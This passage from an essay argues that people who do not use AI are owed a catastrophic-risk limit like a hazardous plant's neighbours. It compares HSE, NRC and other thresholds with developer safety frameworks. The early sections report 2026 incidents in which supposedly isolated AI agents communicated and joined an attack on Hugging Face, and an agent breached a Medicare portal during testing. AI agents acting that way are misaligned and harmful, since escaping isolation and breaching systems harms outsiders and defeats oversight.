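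A model can be dangerous before anyone can buy it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that a system could escape its developer's control or be stolen during development. They also cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. The EU's AI Act reflects this danger. Under the Act, a system that screens job applicants is "high-risk" because of what employers use it for, whereas a general-purpose model can pose "systemic risk" because of its capabilities alone. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

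Two incidents in 2026 harmed outsiders in this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

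Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the Medicare breach also happened during a test run, and that OpenAI had no sign that the agent had reached patients' personal details. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but no Australian could have prevented the breach by refusing to use ChatGPT.

### The argument for a public-facility standard

The case for treating non-users like a plant's neighbours can be set out as follows:

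1. Developers of advanced AI expose people who do not use it to a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Those people have not consented to the risk and cannot avoid it at a reasonable cost.
3. A hazardous plant's neighbours are entitled to a limit on their risk because somebody else puts them in danger without their consent, and they cannot easily get away.
4. No difference between the two cases justifies weaker protection for non-users.
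5. So non-users are entitled to a limit at least as protective as the one for a plant's neighbours.

The claim that the risk is serious is the most disputed, but some of the evidence for it comes from the industry itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than humans, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. If the owner of a chemical plant described its risks this way, the town would question him closely before granting planning permission.

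These are opinions rather than measurements, and Khlaaf and Myers West would reject them as speculation. But both also worry that AI will make critical infrastructure easier to attack, and the argument applies to any risk too large to ignore, whether or not it includes extinction.

Kierans and colleagues point out that under nuclear law, a plant's operator remains liable for harm that intruders cause if the operator failed to secure the plant. A developer that makes dangerous help easy to obtain is in a similar position. The comparison is a good answer to a developer who might argue that a terrorist who makes a weapon with its model is the one who exposes people to the risk.

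Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. This fits Thomson's view that people have their claims without having to object first. But critics should at least have to describe a believable way for a disaster to happen, since anyone can imagine one for any product. The attack on Hugging Face makes it easier to believe that agents could get out of a test and do damage elsewhere.

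Some non-users would accept the risk if asked, perhaps because they are ill and hope that AI will find a cure. Similarly, some neighbours of a chemical works are glad to have it there, but a limit is still needed to protect the others.

The weakest step in the argument may be its claim about why regulators limit the risk to a plant's neighbours. Regulators do mention that the risk is imposed, but they also base their limits on what the industry can achieve at a reasonable cost. The comparison therefore supports having a limit for non-users more strongly than it supports copying any particular number.

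### When everyone faces the same risk

Häggström compares the release of a powerful model to a taxi ride. The driver comes to a bridge that has begun to open and asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

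Suppose two of the passengers say yes and the third says no. The driver can't jump the gap with only two of them on board. If he respects the refusal, the willing passengers get the same protection as the unwilling one.

A nuclear plant can allow its workers 20 times the radiation dose it allows the public, because walls and distance separate the two groups. Nothing would separate users of AI from non-users in a catastrophe that killed everyone. If users would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year but the limit for non-users were 1 in a million, the developer would have to meet the stricter limit, and users would get the extra protection whether they wanted it or not.

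The voluntariness factor has no effect on the limit for extinction, because extinction would kill users and non-users alike. Whether the factor is Starr's 1,000 or HSE's 10, the limit for people who have not consented applies. The factor could still matter for harms that fall on users alone. For example, a regulator could reasonably let adults use a chatbot that sometimes gives bad investment advice, provided they know it does. An epidemic would be much closer to extinction, since it would infect non-users too.

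People also differ in how much extinction risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. He can accept that risk for himself but not on behalf of his neighbour, who would unavoidably share it. Yet a rule that always followed the most cautious person on Earth would forbid nearly everything, so the limit has to come from a public decision rather than from anyone's private tolerance.

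### Benefits to people who do not use AI

Non-users may gain a great deal from AI. A drug developed with AI works equally well for a patient who has never used a chatbot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

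His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that after a successful launch they would have 1,400, because their yearly chance of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

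or when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be one-third.

These are averages, and the threshold depends on how long a person would otherwise live. The table applies Bostrom's formula to an old person with six years left and a young person with 60.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years | Highest risk worth taking for 20 extra years |
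|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6% | 77% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

If superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise added 20 years to each life, an old person's remaining life expectancy would rise from six years to 13, while a young person's would fall from 60 to 40. Launching it would in effect take 20 years from the young person to give seven to the old one, and a high average life expectancy would not make that fair.

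The comparison with surgery also weakens Bostrom's case, because surgeons ask for consent before they operate. A surgeon who operated on a patient against his will could not defend himself by pointing out that the operation raised the patient's life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper mainly over consent. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is guessing, but nobody has shown that people would accept a 97% chance of dying.

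Bostrom could reasonably answer that people who are dying now have not consented to a delay either. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of superintelligence killing eight billion people by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year of safety work might well achieve that if the risk were 20%, but would be unlikely to if it were 1%.

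When Bostrom includes the possibility that safety work lowers the risk over time, delaying the launch is often best in his model, usually by less than ten years. He suggests moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only the interests of people alive today. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about the harm a long delay could do than as a case against any limit.

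Benefits to non-users should affect how strict the limit on their risk is, but non-users still need a limit, just as a power station's neighbours have one even though they use electricity. Non-users may also lose from AI that works as intended. Häggström expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market, and a translator who has lost her job to it has less reason to accept additional danger from it. A limit on catastrophic risk would also leave many benefits of present systems in place, such as hospital software that reads scans.

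### Permission from elected governments

Democratic governments could have banned advanced AI but have mostly let companies build it, so a developer might argue that voters' representatives have decided to allow it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to support the British bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

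Governments have decided not to ban AI, but that does not mean they would accept any amount of risk from it. When a government permits a chemical works, it does so on the condition that the works meets limits that protect the neighbours.

Elections also give no say to people in other countries, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. If an American company's AI agent breaks into an Australian health service, its patients can't vote against the American officials who let the company run its tests. The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age. That would give Australians some protection, but mostly after a company had taken the risk.

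Even within a country, a vote is weaker consent if voters can't later reverse the decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to withdraw their consent to something the government is already doing. Voters who regret a new motorway can elect a council that closes it, but they could not reverse an extinction or recall a dangerous model once thousands of people had copies.

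Häggström thinks that democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In 2025 he saw no such elections. Few policies would meet this standard, but it may be justified for the rare policy that could kill everyone.

### Who sets the tolerance

Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr's work to argue that the public must decide how much risk to tolerate. On their account, Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only estimate the size of a risk. He saw experts deciding whether the risk was acceptable as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of making that decision themselves. They want new bodies, drawn from civil society, legislatures and the courts, to decide how much risk to tolerate, including how many deaths to allow and whom to protect.

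They do not use Starr's factor of 1,000, and their argument does not depend on whether anyone chose to use AI. It would apply equally to a technology that everyone used. This is an advantage for catastrophic risk, where users and non-users are in much the same position.

Starr's work fits slightly awkwardly with Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, because in 1969 he calculated what the public would accept from accident records, without asking it, and in 1981 he proposed numerical limits of his own. Khlaaf and Myers West also write that broad democratic deliberation largely produced the older safety thresholds. That gives the regulators too much credit, since an advisory committee of experts did much of the early work on the NRC's goals. But the difference they care about is real, because the NRC answers to Congress and the head of an AI company does not.

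People who take extinction more seriously have reached a similar conclusion without relying on Starr. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, observe that governments don't let makers of food and medicines be the only judges of whether their products are safe. AI companies were still the only judges of their own products when the paper was written. Google, for example, set its own threshold for help with cyberattacks, and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Newman and colleagues want government, universities and civil society to help set such thresholds, because the risks are "risks to all of us".

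### Asking the public first

Some campaigners want the public's approval before anyone builds superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists a varied group of signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In March 2026 a coalition that included trade unions and religious groups repeated both conditions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition also asked for independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that they may not be able to control.

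Polling suggests that the public has not approved. Comments on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quote a survey in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The respondents probably wanted much better evidence of safety than they thought companies had. A literal demand for proof would rule out superintelligence for good, because nobody can prove that a complicated machine will never fail.

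Approval is harder to define. Häggström rejects informed consent in the medical sense because giving every person a veto would stop any large project. He quotes Hansson's objection that anything less should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström settles for approval by a solid majority of the world's population.

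If 60% of the world's eight billion people approved, the other 3.2 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. A large share of them would be children, who couldn't vote. Like the 300 residents who lost the vote on the chemical plant, they would need a ceiling on the risk, since the vote would not protect them.

Of the Future of Life Institute's two conditions, scientific consensus on safety roughly corresponds to a ceiling on risk, although the statement gives no number, and public support to a vote on whether to go ahead. Either condition would be inadequate alone. Public support alone would let a majority accept a 10% chance of extinction for everyone, while scientific consensus alone might lead to a superintelligence that was safe but that most people did not want.

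Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of development. Organisers usually choose members by lot. Of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world, only about 40 would be American, so people outside the countries that build AI would have a large majority. Like a parliament, the assembly could not consent on behalf of everyone else, and it would depend on governments to enforce its decisions. But its members would have time to hear the evidence, unlike respondents to a telephone poll.

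### Stopping a single developer

A developer may say that stopping its own work would not make non-users safer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, who owns a competing company, has said he joined the race because it would happen without him. He may be right. Suppose four companies each create a catastrophic risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If one closes and its staff and customers move to the other three, the total could stay at about 4 in 1,000. It could rise if the company that closed was the most careful.

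It is fair to object that if one company stopped, its rivals would continue, but a public-facility standard would apply to all of them. A limit for chemical plants covers every plant in the country, so an owner who complies does not lose business to a competitor who doesn't. People don't normally accept this excuse from others either. A factory owner can't justify poisoning a river by showing that a rival would have poisoned it instead. A company has a better defence if its presence lowers the total risk, for instance by developing safety methods that its competitors adopt. It should have to show this to somebody independent, since every AI company has a reason to believe it about itself.

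The objection is stronger between countries, because no government can impose a limit on the whole world. Landemore and Tang say that fear of losing to China is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules. They compare the situation to the stag hunt in game theory, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only if he expects someone else to leave.

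Suppose a slowdown by both countries is worth 10 to each, racing while the other slows down is worth 6, racing together is worth 4, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each country then does best by slowing down if it expects the other to do the same. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will slow down. Landemore and Tang think this would require verification and a witness whom all sides trust. They doubt that evaluators can provide that assurance while companies hire the evaluators and write the risk thresholds.

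If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, each country would do better to race even if it were sure that the other would slow down. An agreement would then need penalties as well as assurance. A government that expects lasting military dominance from winning, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, may well see the situation this way. Landemore and Tang's diagnosis may therefore be too hopeful. In either case, non-users could still have a claim to protection, but their own government can't fully provide it without the cooperation of other governments.

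### A hazard without a boundary

A plant's neighbours are a definite group, so the owner can warn them, install sirens, consult them about an expansion or buy their houses. The risk also falls with distance, which means a regulator can protect people by keeping them away. None of this is possible for a catastrophe that could reach anyone on Earth, and one might conclude that the comparison with a plant fails.

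Non-users of AI have a stronger claim to protection than neighbours of a hazardous plant, because they cannot escape the risk by moving. The plant's neighbours could move away, yet there is still a limit on the risk the plant may impose on them.

Another precedent, the first nuclear test, involved a danger without a boundary. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, although their report ended by saying that more work was highly desirable. The test went ahead in New Mexico in July 1945. The atmosphere could not in fact have ignited, but nobody was certain of that at the time. If it had, a shepherd in Mongolia would have died along with the people who built the bomb. It would be strange to say he had less claim to protection than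 a rancher near the test site because he was one of two billion people in danger rather than one of a few thousand.

A non-user is in effect a neighbour of every AI developer. Häggström warns that a risk that looks tolerable for one release adds up over many. If each release had a 2% chance of causing human extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under one-half (0.98³⁵). A limit on the risk from each company or model would therefore protect non-users only if somebody also tracked the total.

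The absence of a boundary also makes compensation much less useful. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, and note that American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. The cap makes it easier to pay victims quickly, but damage above it could go uncompensated. The damage from an epidemic that killed millions could exceed what any AI company or its insurers could pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Non-users therefore depend even more than a nuclear plant's neighbours on the precautions developers take beforehand.

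## What a public-facility limit would require of AI developers

How strict those precautions would need to be depends on which existing limit a regulator applied to AI. A limit on individual risk is the easiest to apply, because each person's risk of dying in a human extinction equals the probability of extinction. The UK Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for the public would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, and its "broadly acceptable" level would allow 1 in a million.

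### Why a limit on individual risk is too weak

With about 8.2 billion people in the world, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that everyone dies amounts to an average of 820,000 deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in a million amounts to 8,200. At a chemical works with 1,000 neighbours, the same limits allow an average of one death every ten years and one every 1,000 years. A limit on each person's risk protects people near a plant reasonably well because so few people live there.

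Smaller catastrophes make the weakness clearer. If someone started an epidemic with a model's help that killed 10 million people, and everyone on Earth was equally likely to be among them, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 820. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on individual risk would allow such an epidemic every 12 years, and a limit of 1 in a million would allow one every 1,200 years.

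A developer could reply that AI may also save lives. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI prevented 1.3% of those deaths, it would offset an average loss of 820,000. This would be a good argument if the 820,000 were scattered deaths, such as those from the side effects of new drugs. It is weaker for extinction, which would also prevent all future births and leave nobody to correct the mistake.

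### Extending the British criterion to everyone on Earth

Extending HSE's criterion for societal risk (1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths) in proportion to the number of deaths gives

F = 1/5,000 × 50/N = 0.01/N

where N is the number of deaths and F is the highest yearly probability of an accident that kills at least that many. For 8.2 billion deaths, F is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 820 billion a year. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. If such impacts happened once every 66 million years, the limit for AI would be more than 10,000 times lower than the risk from asteroids.

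This figure has little authority because it extrapolates from a judgment about Canvey Island to an event with 164 million times as many deaths. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the tolerable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The Dutch formula requires an accident with twice as many deaths to be about a quarter as likely. Applying that rule to HSE's starting point would give a limit of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, which is 164 million times lower than this figure.

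Regulators disagree even about accidents of a familiar scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations set the threshold at 1 in a billion. The table applies these two limits to extinction, along with others that regulators use to protect the public. It extends the societal limits in proportion to the number of deaths.

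| Limit | Highest chance of extinction | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | 820,000 a year |
| HSE, broadly acceptable individual risk | 1 in a million a year | 8,200 a year |
| NRC, goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million a year | 4,100 a year |
| British transport limit, extended from 1,000 deaths | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year | 1 in 10 years |
| HSE societal criterion, extended from 50 deaths | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year | 1 in 100 years |
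| FAA limit on expected casualties, per model instead of per launch | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per model | 1 per 10,000 models |
| Swiss limit, extended from 1,000 deaths | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year | 1 in a million years |

The strictest yearly limit in the table is nearly a trillion times lower than the loosest, so a regulator could probably find a respectable precedent for the limit they already wanted.

The societal criterion is more useful for smaller disasters, which need less extrapolation. For an AI-enabled attack that kills 1,000 people or more, HSE's formula gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. That death toll is only 20 times the 50 deaths HSE started from.

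### How much the voluntariness factor matters

HSE's upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, can serve as a rough measure of the risk that a regulator lets people choose. Dividing it by the voluntariness factor gives a limit for people who have not chosen the risk.

| Voluntariness factor | Limit on the yearly chance of extinction | Average deaths a year | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
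| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,200 | 0.01% |

These differences are large, but limiting societal risk makes a larger one. HSE's extended societal criterion permits a risk 82 million times lower than HSE's individual limit for the public. Even if everyone on Earth agreed to the risk and the regulator loosened the societal criterion by Starr's factor of 1,000 in return, the limit would be about 1 in 820 million a year, still far below any of the individual limits in the table. For catastrophic AI risk, therefore, the size of the voluntariness factor matters less than whether regulators limit the total number of deaths at all.

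### Estimates of the risk

The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year over a century. If the whole 5% were a risk of extinction rather than of a permanent loss of power, it would be five times HSE's upper limit for the public, 500 times the broadly acceptable level, and about 400 million times the extended societal criterion.

Developers would have to remove 80% of that risk to meet the upper limit, which sounds like the aim of an ambitious safety programme. To reach the broadly acceptable level, they would have to remove 99.8%, which is closer to what aircraft makers have achieved over many decades of learning from crashes.

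The respondents gave their answers before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems. A sceptic might still think that 5% was 100 times too high. That would make the risk 1 in 200,000 a year, which is well within HSE's upper limit but five times the broadly acceptable level and about 4 million times the extended societal criterion. AI would meet that last criterion only if the chance of extinction over the next century were about 1 in 8 billion or less.

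*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Such a range could include both the researchers' median and the sceptic's figure, in which case a regulator could not say whether AI met HSE's upper limit for the public.

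### What developers say they will tolerate

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

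Some developers described the severity of harm. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI did not specify a tolerance for losing control of a model, and Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and set no acceptance criteria for them.

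HSE's formula could supply the missing probabilities. It gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills 100 people or more, and 1 in 100,000 a year for one that kills 1,000 or more. These limits would be reasonable first targets for xAI and OpenAI because they are close to the range HSE designed its criterion for. A regulator would still have to decide whether the limits applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

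Low scores do not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, took their criteria from its proposal for managing AI risk, and call the standard aspirational. They also judged only what the companies had written, and a company could take more or less care in practice than it promises publicly. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a report on the model and its tests.

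Companies also have a reason to be vague. As Stelling and colleagues explain, under a Californian law a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths below 1 in 100,000, the state would have something to check. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to prevent "severe" harm. These fines work better if someone other than the company sets the limit.

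Governments have mostly not written a public-facility limit for AI. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed the main approaches to AI regulation in Europe, China and the United States and found that none specified an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms.

A limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. HSE can close a chemical works that presents an intolerable risk. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short, but it removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues had given the earlier version of its policy 34%, the highest overall score of the 12 they assessed.

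### Counting only the added risk

Some developers measure a model's risk by how much it adds to existing risk, which they call marginal risk. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

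Ziosi and colleagues report the criticism that this approach can lead to a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises unnoticed. Suppose the models already in use create a 1 in a million yearly chance of catastrophe, and each new one raises the total by 10%. Every developer could truthfully say its model added little. After 50 releases the risk would be 117 times as high, or about 1 in 8,500 a year, which is above HSE's upper limit for the public.

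Marginal risk is still a sensible measure if the comparison is with a world without AI. People hacked power stations before chatbots existed, and a developer should not be held responsible for those attacks. For dangers of this kind, Koessler and colleagues favour counting only the increase in risk, provided it is measured in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also recognise that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

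Limits for chemical plants work roughly this way. HSE does not count neighbours' car accidents against a plant, but the owner can't add the risk from the plant next door to the baseline and then ask for permission to impose that much risk. If AI companies could add each other's risks to the baseline, each dangerous release would loosen the limit for the next.

A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but a regulator would have to divide it up. If the total were 1 in a million a year, ten developers with equal shares would each get 1 in 10 million. If each developer's models could cause a catastrophe in four ways, the limit for each way would be 1 in 40 million. According to Koessler and colleagues, the FAA once divided its limit for rocket launches by hazard, allowing 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100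 in a million for all three.

### Whether anyone could show compliance

In 1976 the physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued that nobody could convincingly support accident probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor-year. He reasoned that nuclear power systems were so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis was large enough to make "the tiny computed probability of accident" meaningless (quoted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

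Holdren's point can be written as a formula. Let p be the yearly probability that a developer calculates, e the chance that the calculation is seriously wrong, and q the true probability if it is. The risk that a regulator should then assume is

(1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose a developer calculates that its model meets the extended societal criterion of 1.2 × 10⁻¹². If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, or about 80,000 times the limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of error. To meet the limit, the developer's analysts could make such a mistake no more than once in about 80 million analyses.

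The same developer would meet the individual limit of 1 in a million, so Holdren's objection does not rule out every numerical limit. But it is generous to assume that the chance of serious error is only 1 in 1,000. Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death and give the odds that each answer was right. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Experts can be just as overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it.

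If the chance of error were 1 in 10 instead, the developer's risk would be 1 in 100,000, which would meet HSE's upper limit for the public but not its broadly acceptable level.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), criticism of it was so severe that the commission disavowed its executive summary. The official review committee was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that earlier engineers had used such calculations only to compare designs, because the overall probabilities could be very inaccurate. An AI developer could likewise show that one set of safeguards was safer than another without knowing how safe either was.

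A good safety record would not be enough to show that AI developers meet the limit. As a rule of thumb, after n years without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 years, and 1 in a million would take 3 million. The world's 400 or so power reactors can together accumulate 30,000 reactor-years in 75 years. We cannot pool experience this way for a global AI catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe. Developers also change their models every few months, so a record built on older models may not apply to newer ones.

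### What could stand in for a number

Campos and colleagues propose translating a risk tolerance into pairs of measurements that a developer can make. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, measures how dangerous a model is. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a matching level.

Suppose 100 people try each year to use a model to make a pathogen that would kill at least 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with the model's help. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 100. HSE's formula allows 1 in 100,000, so the safeguards have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attackers. If a better model raised each attacker's chance to 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000.

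If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. A regulator should therefore ask how many determined attackers the safeguards stop, rather than how many requests. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable target of either kind for its safeguards against misuse.

Testers can measure how well the filter works, but experts have to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic and how likely each is to succeed. A company has an interest in low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so that no single person can steer the result. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but small biases still multiply. If five experts each halve the probability of their own step to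 please the company, the final estimate will be 32 times too low.

Levy and Perl would have a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and then use statistical tests to check whether a system met it. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. It suits that kind of product because pedestrians don't try to make the brakes fail, but it is less suited to a model's safeguards, since terrorists would search for the one prompt in a million that gets past them. Levy and Perl's certificate accordingly excludes deliberate attacks.

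Another substitute is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a weak model the argument can be simple. If experts who try hard to get help with a weapon learn nothing they could not find in a library, the developer doesn't need to calculate a tiny probability. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not try to cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

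All these substitutes need a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, although Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often leave it out. A developer whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 should aim for a hundredth of the limit. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, which seems right when the alternative is waiting for estimates that may never become precise.

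In 2024 Koessler and colleagues recommended that numerical risk limits inform decisions about AI but not determine them, because the estimates were too unreliable. They expected companies to rely mainly on tests of a model's capabilities and to use the risk limits to set the thresholds for those tests. Their caution about the estimates is sensible, but a company can easily ignore a limit that only informs its decisions when a competitor is about to release something. They also suggested a stronger version, in which a company that exceeds the limit must notify a regulator, which might then be able to veto the release. An uncertain estimate is good enough for this, since it only has to show that someone outside the company should look at the evidence.

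A veto on release would come too late for a model that escaped or was stolen during development. But most of the preparation does not require a finished model. Campos and colleagues point out that, before the final training run, a developer can study how harm might occur, set its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need. A regulator could require that work before the run begins, as a chemical company must get planning permission before it builds a plant.
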